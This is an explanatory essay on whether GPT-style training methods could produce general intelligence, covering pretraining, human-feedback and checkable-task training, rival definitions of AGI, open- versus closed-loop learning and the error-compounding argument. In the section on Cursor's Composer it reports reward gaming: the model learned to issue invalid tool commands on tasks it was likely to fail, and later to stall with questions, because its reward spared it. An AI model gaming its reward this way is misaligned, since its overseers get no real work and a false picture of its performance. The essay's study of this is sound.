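# Can the Methods Behind GPT-Style Models Lead to General Intelligence, and What Would a Closed-Loop Self-Learning System Change?

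## How GPT-style models are trained and what "general intelligence" means

GPT-style models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are large neural networks that read and write text. Engineers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, then adjust them with several further kinds of training. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

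Researchers disagree about whether the methods behind these models can produce such a machine, partly because they disagree about what "general" means. Some think that text prediction followed by correction from human feedback cannot produce it, and that general intelligence needs a system that learns by itself from the consequences of its own actions, perhaps in the physical world. Others think general intelligence is close or has already been reached. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI.

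### Pretraining

A GPT-style model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the output scores better on some measure. Each stage of training uses a different measure or different data.

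One question can serve as an example throughout: what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use it as a sample test of common sense. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, nobody puts this question to the model. The model meets bottles only in passing, in sentences such as "The bottle slipped from her hand, hit the concrete and shattered." The network receives everything up to "and", and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

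loss = −ln p(next token | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the network gave "shattered" a probability of 0.40. The loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. If the network had given it 0.02, the loss would be 3.91, and if it had been certain, the loss would be zero. An algorithm then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Next time, "shattered" might get 0.41 in the same place. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens in the collection.

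The procedure is simple, but doing it well takes more than grammar. "Shattered" is a good guess after "concrete" and a poor one after "pillow", and a network that tells the two apart must carry some information about glass and surfaces. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 about OpenAI's GPT-3, uses arithmetic to explain how this might happen. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums, but not every sum in an internet-sized collection, so after enough examples a compact procedure that adds will predict better than a list of answers. Gwern presents this as a suggestion about a question that researchers were still debating.

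### Supervised training on demonstrations

A network fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may well follow the bottle question with another question instead of an answer, because questions often follow one another on school worksheets. To address this, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adjusted to follow instructions. Its training method became the classic one.

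They hired about 40 contractors and had them write examples of good answers. The resulting set had about 13,000 training prompts. For the bottle, a contractor might write: "It will almost certainly break. Keep bare feet away and sweep up the pieces." The model then trains on these examples with much the same loss as before. The difference, as *OpenRLHF* (2024) sets it out, is that the loss covers the tokens of the written answer, given the instruction:

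loss = −Σ ln p(answer token | instruction, earlier answer tokens)

Thirteen thousand examples are very few compared with the pretraining text, so they can add little knowledge about glass. They mostly change how the model uses the knowledge it already has.

### Human-feedback training

Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. With these pairs they trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Its loss for one pair is

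loss = −ln σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If the reward model scores "It will almost certainly break" at 2.0 and "Glass is made from sand" at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to an estimated 82% chance that a contractor would prefer the first answer, and a loss of 0.20.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes up this quantity:

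objective = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations. The second term is a penalty that grows as π makes an answer more likely than π₀ did, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Without it, training could push the model towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

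Suppose a plain answer about the bottle earns a reward of 2.0, and the new model makes it 20 times as likely as the old one did. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training recipes, used a β of 0.05 for most of its runs. At that setting the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or 0.15, which leaves the plain answer with 1.85. Suppose another answer, stuffed with reassurance and needless warnings, earns 2.4, but the new model makes it about 160,000 times as likely. Over 60 tokens, that requires only that each become 1.22 times as likely. The penalty is 0.60, which leaves 1.80, so the plain answer scores higher. For larger reward models, the paper used a lower β of 0.0325. The plain answer would then score 1.90 and the stuffed one 2.01, so the stuffed answer would come out ahead. A lower β is safe only if the reward model is good enough not to overrate the stuffing, and the paper found that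 only its larger reward models benefited from the lower setting.

The InstructGPT objective had a third term, γ times the average log-probability of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because human-feedback training had lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading and translation.

This training made the model much more useful. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But their ratings are noisy, since two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. They also judge only text, not physical results. Each exercise ends after one answer and one score, so the model never has to respond to the consequences of its answer.

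### Training on checkable tasks

For some tasks, a program can score the answers. A test suite can run a piece of code, and a proof checker can check a proof line by line. A program could also score the bottle question if it were reworded to ask how fast a bottle that falls from 1.2 metres is moving when it hits the ground. The answer is √(2 × 9.81 × 1.2), or about 4.85 metres per second, and a program can compare any reply with that number.

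In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, writing out its working each time. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes every token of the right attempts more likely, including the intermediate steps, and every token of the wrong ones less likely. The model therefore learns ways of working that tend to end in right answers, even if no person ever demonstrated them. OpenAI used this kind of training to produce the "reasoning models" it introduced in 2024, which write at length before they answer.

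The original question shows a limit of the method. A marking program cannot determine whether a particular bottle would survive a fall from knee height onto wet concrete unless it has a good simulator or someone drops bottles to find out.

### In-context learning and tools

All of these stages change the model's weights, which normally stay fixed once it is in use. The model can still adapt to the text in its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user types "cup, carpet: no; bottle, concrete: yes; plate, tile: yes; vase, pillow:", a capable model will continue with "no", even though the user never stated the rule. Gwern considered this ability the real surprise of GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next token but could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. It works because the model uses every earlier token to compute the next one, so the examples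 affect the result much as a change of weights would. The effect lasts only while the text remains in the model's input and is gone in a new session, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

Tools extend this further. An agent, in this sense, is a model inside a program that runs the commands the model writes. The program adds each result to the text, and the model reads it before writing the next command. Such an agent could look up drop tests for glass bottles, write a small simulation, and, if the simulation crashes, read the error message and fix the code. OpenAI's examples for GPT-6 Astra, according to Fried's account of the launch, include laying out a circuit board in design software and drafting a tax return from a wage statement.

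The leading models of 2026 are products of all these stages together. OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and that for the first time other models had played a significant role in supervising the training. Such a model still produces one token at a time, but later training has shifted its probabilities away from estimates of what a human writer would put next and towards whatever scored well. An argument that assumes "it has only learned to predict text" therefore may not apply to the models now in use. The sceptic has to show that the later stages share the defect, or else base the argument on something those stages don't change, such as the fixed weights or the lack of physical experience.

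### Rival meanings of general intelligence

The term AGI began as a contrast with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. People often confuse how broad a system is with how good it is. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed in September 2026, cares mainly about breadth, so he thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Most definitions also set a level of ability, and human level is the natural choice.

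Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. To measure this, they borrowed from the psychology of intelligence testing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had largely ignored this field in their own debate about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues split intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each and scored two OpenAI models.

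| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

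The scores for individual abilities deserve more attention than the totals. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally, because a system that retains nothing between sessions loses only 10 points out of 100 even though it may not be generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a model with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability. They also deliberately leave out physical skills. The scores predate the models of 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written early that year, Todd expected newer models with good supporting software to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that they would reach 100%.

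Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a looser version of the same idea and argue, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current language models already qualify. As Erika Johnson summarises their case for the University of California, they argue that no person masters every field, that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and that the models now pass tests at the level of olympiad medallists and doctoral students. Philosophers objected in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, a look-up table big enough to hold a good reply to everything, which would behave well without being intelligent. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues start from "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" but later dismiss tasks that need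 a body as a human-centred bias. Story seems right, but his objection weakens the argument only for physical tasks, which Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by an economic test, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and judged in early 2026 that this was clearly not so. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), objects that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and labour markets, which have little to do with intelligence. The test does track something with large consequences, but OpenAI's leaders do not use it consistently. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" within weeks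 of Brockman's announcement.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, holds a related view: a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better. Chen and colleagues reject this outright, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true while the rules of chess stay the same, but if they changed, the quick learner would probably adapt better. Much of the argument over GPT-style models is about whether the world is more like chess with fixed rules or chess with changing ones.

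Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would drop the term "general intelligence". *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), argues that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot see what we are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, the greatest human chess player, loses to an ordinary chess program. The paper adds that no machine could be good at everything either, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no single learning method is best on every problem.

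Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these. Both sides can be right because they use "general" differently. LeCun and his co-authors want to replace "general intelligence" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people are incapable. This is a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult, so in rejecting the older term they are not predicting that machines will remain less capable than people.

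### Three readings of "could lead to"

The claim that GPT-style methods could lead to general intelligence can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The boldest reading is that larger networks, more data and more computing power will alone produce the missing abilities. Gwern's scaling hypothesis is the best-known statement of this kind, although it describes simple networks learning from "diverse experiences", which need not mean text. In the table above, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. More scale does not obviously help with memory storage, because a model whose weights stay fixed during use has nowhere to keep what it learns.

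A more moderate reading is that present methods suffice with ordinary improvements. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) went through the table row by row and asked how large an advance each gap would need. They sort advances into routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer, the network design underneath all GPT-style models. They judge that nearly every gap needs only routine engineering, but that continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience during use, needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift. Their conclusion depends on the definition they apply, which Khoja helped to write. Continual learning might also take more than an ordinary improvement, since a method that lets a model rewrite its own weights during use might be just what the sceptics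 say is missing.

On the weakest reading, present models need not become general themselves, but could become one part of a system that is. Gwern expected large text models to be "plugged into" other systems to supply knowledge of the world and of language. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that today's models will "absolutely" not reach human-level intelligence, but he accepts a version of this idea and foresees language as "an interface to a system that thinks". He has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the rest of that system.

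Or GPT-style models might help someone find the missing part. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from an AI that can do all of AI research by itself, and say that such an AI could arrive before or after AGI. Todd also thinks that automated AI research could come first and bring fully general AI soon afterwards. If so, a sceptic could be right about what GPT-style models lack but wrong about how long it will stay missing. An argument against this possibility would have to show that AI research itself requires the missing ability.

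## What separates an open-loop from a closed-loop learning system

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes working as intended. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for a set number of minutes each hour, whatever the temperature of the room. Adding a thermostat makes the system closed-loop, because the thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heater on or off.

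Suppose a 4-kilowatt heater warms a house that loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. A timer that runs the heater half the time supplies 2 kilowatts on average, which keeps the house 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. When it is 0 °C outside, the house stays at 20 °C. When it is −10 °C outside, the timer still runs the heater half the time, so the house cools to 10 °C. A thermostat set to 20 °C would hold that temperature by running the heater three-quarters of the time. If someone opened a window on the 0 °C day and doubled the heat loss, the thermostat would still keep the house at 20 °C by running the heater continuously.

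The thermostat does all this without any information about windows or weather. A heating system would otherwise have to measure the furnace flame, the open windows, the wind and the sunlight, according to the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI). Measuring the temperature itself is much easier.

But a thermostat doesn't learn. After ten winters it still follows the rule it was built with. To learn, it would need another loop, for example one that recorded how long the house took to warm up yesterday and used that to decide when to start the heater today. In a closed-loop learning system, feedback changes the rule as well as the next action.

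### Worley's definition and Reynolds's amendment

Gordon Seidoh Worley's essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (AI Alignment Forum, 2024) applies the distinction to AI. Worley calls a system open-loop if its inputs are independent of its outputs, and closed-loop if its outputs come back as inputs. An open-loop paperclip machine follows its plan no matter how few paperclips it makes, so someone else has to improve it. A closed-loop machine can detect the shortfall and adjust, if its designers gave it circuits that respond usefully. Worley considers open-loop AI less dangerous because whoever makes each improvement has a chance to judge it, and proposes legal limits on closed-loop AI.

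Taken literally, this definition covers too much. A GPT-style model reads every token it has written before it writes the next, so its outputs come back as inputs even when nobody reads them. Jordan Reynolds raised this problem in a comment under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* and proposed that a closed-loop system must also get back an evaluation of its output against some objective, as well as the output itself. Reynolds adds that an AI needs an objective it can apply during use to change its behaviour without a training process run by people. Reynolds's example is a design by LeCun that works much like model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller predicts the results of several possible plans, carries out the first step of the best one, measures what happened and plans again. Factories have used such controllers since the mid-1990s, some with neural networks,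 and engineers limit how far and how fast the controller may change anything.

The amendment is an improvement because it excludes the poem-writing model but still includes the thermostat, since the gap between the measured and the chosen temperature is an evaluation. But it doesn't specify what the evaluation has to change. An agent that reads an error message and fixes its code meets Reynolds's condition, even though its weights stay the same. *The Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the opening chapter of a draft of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, uses a different criterion. It calls reinforcement learning problems closed-loop because the learner's actions influence its later inputs.

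### Five questions in one term

People who call a system "closed-loop" may have any of these questions in mind:

- Do the system's actions change what it sees next?
- Who or what scores the result?
- Do the weights change?
- Who chooses the tasks and the data?
- Is the environment physical, simulated or digital?

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give the mathematics behind the question about actions. In supervised training, inputs x come from a fixed probability distribution D(x), and the algorithm looks for a function h that makes the expected loss small:

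expected loss = Σ D(x) · L(y, h(x))

Here y is the right output and L measures how far h(x) is from it. The output of h does not affect which x comes next. Reinforcement learning has no fixed D(x). The learner chooses x, observes a reward R(x), and searches for the x that gives the highest reward. Their example is a person walking around with a mobile phone to find a signal. Each step determines the next reading, but no reading shows which way to walk. Active learning, in which the learner picks the examples it trains on, falls between the two.

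Scoring can work where demonstration fails because, as Barto and Dietterich point out, people can often judge attempts at a task that few or none of them can do well, such as playing master-level chess. The score can come from a person, a reward model, a test suite, the rules of a game or a sensor. This choice largely determines how many cycles a system can run before it has to wait for a person.

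For changes to the weights, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, offer a useful notation:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns the old θ and s into new ones. In an agent with fixed weights, θ′ = θ and only s changes. If such an agent enters a date in the wrong format and gets an error, it can save a note about the format and read it next time. An update to the weights would make the mistake less likely without any note. Both count as learning on this definition, but they don't work equally well everywhere. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that methods which change only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage of a test but did worse on later tasks.

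Zhao and colleagues also rank systems in five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. On the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. On the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, within a familiar kind of task. On the third, it must also apply its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, and on the fourth, it must design its own investigations of problems that others supply. On the fifth, it also chooses which problems to study.

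The environment affects how reliable the feedback is. A simulation may misrepresent what it models, whereas a digital environment can be the real thing, so a command that deletes a file really deletes it. Cursor makes a programming tool with its own coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, its engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers train coding models mainly in simulated coding environments, which are much easier to make realistic than simulations for robots. They say the hardest part to simulate is the person giving the instructions.

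### Eight cases

The table puts eight kinds of system through the five questions.

| Case | Do its actions change what it sees next? | What scores the result? | Do the weights change? | Who chooses tasks and data? | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | The token that really came next | Yes | People | Digital: existing text |
| Human-feedback training | Only within one answer | A model of people's judgements | Yes | People choose prompts; the model writes answers | Digital |
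| Training on checkable tasks | Within one attempt, especially with tools | A program | Yes | Mostly people; the model writes attempts | Digital, often simulated |
| AlphaZero | Yes | The rules of the game | Yes | People choose the game; its own play supplies the positions | Simulated board |
| Chatbot with memory files | Yes | Often nothing; sometimes the user or a tool | No, only its saved notes | Users set tasks; the chatbot may choose what to save | Digital |
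| Model updated daily from users' sessions | Yes | Users' reactions, turned into a number | Yes | Users set tasks; engineers design the reward | Digital, with real users |
| Robot fleet learning from its own trials | Yes | Usually people | Yes | People choose tasks; the robots' trials supply data | Physical |
| AI that helps to train its successor | Yes, through the successor | Tests, other models and people | The successor's do | People, with a growing share for the AI | Digital |

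Pretraining has a feedback loop, even though it looks like the clearest example of an open-loop system. The loss guides changes to the weights, much as the gap between the actual and target temperatures guides a thermostat. But the network's predictions don't affect the data it learns from. If it gives a high probability to "bounced" after "The bottle hit the concrete and", that prediction affects neither a real bottle nor the next sentence in the training collection.

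Training from human feedback doesn't need a person at each step, because the reward model scores the answers. But the next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer. If the model advises picking up broken glass with bare hands, its score drops only if the reward model reflects people's disapproval of such advice.

Training on checkable tasks can close the loop much further. When an agent learns to repair software, each command changes what it reads next, and training updates its weights based on the test results. This is a closed loop by Sutton and Barto's criterion, so the reasoning models and agents of 2026 are not products of open-loop training alone. People still choose most of the problems, though, and the weights stop changing when training ends.

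DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of each game determining the winner. It used no human games, so every position it learned from came from its own play. But DeepMind chose which games it would learn and trained a separate network for each. A system can therefore be closed-loop in most respects and still be narrow.

A chatbot with memory files is almost the reverse, a broad system that changes only its notes. Zhao and colleagues tested agents of this kind on 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels, and kept the weights fixed. In one setting, an agent that failed a level received a diagnosis of its mistakes and could try once more. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and supporting software. The best combination passed 47.7% of the levels. These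 agents did receive an evaluation, as Reynolds's amendment requires, but they also got a second try, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the diagnosis.

With Composer, users' reactions also change the model's weights. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, computes new weights and runs tests to check that nothing important has got worse. This takes about five hours. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests edits as a programmer types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer and found that after this training, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

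The same loop let Composer affect its own training data, which a model trained on a fixed set of texts cannot do. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, and that success earns +1 and failure −1. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid command earns zero because the session is discarded. Training therefore taught Composer to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later the model began to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the engineers had to change the reward again. These fixes show that a loop that runs several times a day still needs a lot of human work.

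Robot fleets depend on people in other ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a model shared by 16 two-armed robots on data people had collected, then kept updating it using the robots' own attempts at eight tasks. People could step in during an attempt. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar system with up to 96 robots, in which operators gave the first demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the objects. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end, showing what the robot saw and how it was positioned, and finds similar moments in successful attempts. It then trains the shared model more heavily on what the robots did at those moments.

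That update is supervised training, since the recorded action serves as the correct output. A system can therefore learn from its own actions through supervised training, with the same kind of loss applied to a contractor's example or a robot's own recent attempt. A physical loop may need more human help than a digital one, because a test suite checks code automatically, while people in this experiment had to judge every attempt and reset every scene.

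### Ideas that are easy to confuse with a closed loop

Online learning means updating as experience arrives, instead of training once on a fixed dataset. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rain and corrects itself every evening learns online, but its forecasts don't change the weather, so its data are the same whatever it predicts. Cursor updates Composer less promptly, because it gathers a large batch of data before each update, but the model's behaviour affects that data.

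Continual learning also requires that new learning last and leave earlier skills intact. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, covers continual learning during pretraining, later training, and use after release. A model retrained every month on that month's newspapers might learn continually without acting on anything. AlphaZero did learn from its own moves, but none of its networks had to learn Go without forgetting chess.

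A body is neither necessary nor sufficient for closed-loop learning. An industrial arm that repeats a recorded weld gets no feedback on its work if nothing measures the weld. Sutton and Barto explain that an agent can be just one part of a robot, and that its environment can include other parts of the same robot. For the part that decides when to recharge, the battery is part of the environment. By the same reasoning, a program that works only with files can learn from the consequences of its actions.

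Pursuing a goal is also different from learning. A thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature, and an agent with fixed weights can work towards a user's goal for hours. Conversely, a robot that moves its arm at random and learns only to predict where its hand will end up is learning from its own actions, but it has no preferred place for the hand. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, builds in a goal, because the reward defines what counts as success.

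Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea than any of these. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term for lasting changes that improve how later improvements are made, which in their notation means a better U. Composer gets new weights several times a day, but people designed the procedure that produces them, and the model's updates don't change that procedure. Most closed-loop learners similarly get better at their tasks without getting better at learning.

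### Where the loop begins and ends

Worley raises two objections to the essay's distinction. One is that no real system is open-loop, because in the physical world no one can fully isolate a system's inputs from its outputs. Even the timed heater has a loop if its owner gets cold and resets the timer. Pretraining has one too, because people publish model-written text and developers may train the next model on it.

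The objection is correct, but it rules out only a strict division between open and closed systems. Worley replies that engineers can make a system open-loop for practical purposes by having it ignore weak signals. He concedes in the comments that some systems are "more closed than others", depending on how much information comes back and how much the system uses it. Speed also matters. Composer's behaviour can affect its weights within hours, while a model's published text may reach a successor's pretraining data only months later, as a small part of a vast collection.

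The other objection is that two open-loop systems can form a closed one. For example, one model with fixed weights might write programs while another only grades them. Neither improves by itself, but if the writer reads each grade and revises its program, the pair has feedback that neither had alone. If software also trains the writer on its highest-graded programs, the combination is a closed-loop learner. Two chatbots talking to each other would satisfy Worley's original definition, but they would satisfy Reynolds's only if at least one of them assessed what the other wrote.

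"Closed-loop" describes a whole arrangement, including any people and software in it, so whether a system counts as closed-loop can depend on where its boundary is drawn. The most important example is an AI that helps to train its successor. The AI's own weights may stay fixed while it writes training problems, scores answers or improves the training code, in which case it learns nothing itself. But if the successor then does the same work better for the model after it, the series improves through its own output, and the company around the models is part of the loop. OpenAI's account of how other models helped to supervise GPT-6 Astra's training describes a partial case. How closed that loop is depends on how much the people involved still check and decide, which testing any single model would not reveal.

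Supervised training and physical self-learning are therefore ends of a range. At one end, an algorithm fits a model to examples that people collected beforehand. At the other, a machine would choose its own tasks in the physical world, judge the results with its own sensors and update its own weights, without a person in each cycle. None of the systems in the table does all of that. A leading GPT-style model of 2026 falls at different points on the range at different stages. Pretraining is near the open end, and training on checkable tasks is well towards the closed end. After release, the model's weights normally stay fixed, though saved notes may accumulate. Composer keeps learning while in use, but engineers design and repair its reward. The robot fleets learn from physical results, but still need people to supply the first examples and, in the 96-robot system, to mark each attempt.

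Learning systems have gained the least control over the choice of tasks. Zhao and colleagues place Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, two of the year's main agent products, on the lowest of their five tiers, with early signs of the next tier. These agents can choose some of what they remember, but their users still decide what they work on.

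## The argument that small errors accumulate

A GPT-style model writes one token at a time and cannot delete what it has written. Yann LeCun argues that this alone makes such models unreliable over long outputs. Each token has a small chance of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and once outside, the text never gets back. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the formula from LeCun's slides:

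P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that any one token is a fatal error, and n is the number of tokens. According to the slides, the formula assumes independent errors and the problem is not fixable.

Suppose e is 0.001, or one fatal error per thousand tokens. The probability that an answer of 1,000 tokens, about two pages, is right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 tokens, which a reasoning model may well write on one hard problem, the probability is about 0.005%. The chance of success halves about every 693 tokens. Better training can lower e, but halving e only doubles the length the model can write with the same chance of success. To get 10,000 tokens right nine times out of ten, the model would need an error rate of about one in 95,000 tokens.

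LeCun concludes that the field needs a different kind of system. He bases this partly on a separate argument, that text conveys little of the physical world.

### Constant, independent and beyond repair

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether real models meet its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never correct an error.

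Assuming a constant error rate matters a great deal for predictions about longer texts, but much less within a single text. When each token's risk of error is small, the chance that a text is entirely right depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks, however unevenly they are spread. But suppose the first 1,000 tokens, in which the model chooses its approach, have an error rate of 0.001, and the next 9,000 are only a tenth as risky because they carry out a settled plan. The whole text would then be right about 15% of the time, compared with 0.005% if the initial rate stayed constant.

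The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A model that has understood a problem will probably get most steps right, while one that has misread it will get many wrong, so errors cluster. Suppose a model has an error rate of zero on half its tasks and 0.002 on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but the model now succeeds on about 50% of 10,000-token tasks.

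A reader commenting on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer in its working, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer. If a model with an error rate e of 0.001 per token corrects 99% of its errors, only one token in 100,000 is an uncorrected error, and the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without one rises from 0.005% to about 90%.

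LeCun could answer that this only postpones the trouble, and on these numbers he would be right: at a million tokens the chance is back to 0.005%. That calculation assumes, however, that an error the model misses at first stays missed. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a different model, in which a text can move between being on track and off track, with some chance of returning at every step. If the chance of going wrong is 0.001 per token and the chance of getting back is r, the probability of being on track settles at

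r / (r + 0.001)

With r at 0.01, that is 91%, however long the text becomes. This applies to tasks where only the final state counts, such as whether a finished program works. It doesn't apply to a bank transfer sent to the wrong account. It also requires a way to find old mistakes, so Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between models with a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, and models without one.

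### The older result from imitation learning

Researchers had already proved something similar about imitation learning, in which supervised training fits a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, to what an expert did. Suppose a program learns to steer a car this way and picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert met. One wrong turn of the wheel takes the car towards the verge, where the expert never went. The training data therefore contain nothing about getting back, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too.

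Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 what this can cost. If a bad step costs at most 1 and the drive has T steps, then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ ε T²

The square appears because a longer drive has more chances for an error and more steps left to go wrong after each one. With ε at 0.001, the worst case averages about 5 bad steps in a drive of 100 steps and about 19 in a drive of 200. If the car could always recover within five steps, the averages would be at most 0.5 and 1, so doubling the length of the drive would only double the limit.

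*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, introduced a way to get close to this slower growth. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and works in rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that drives the car in round t as

π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

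where π* is the expert, π̂_t is the learner, and β_t is the expert's share of the driving. The expert then goes through the situations the car got into and marks the right action for each. The algorithm adds these examples to those from all earlier rounds and trains the next policy on the whole collection. After enough rounds, the data include the verge and how to get off it. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly u ε T, where ε now measures errors in the situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In tests on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

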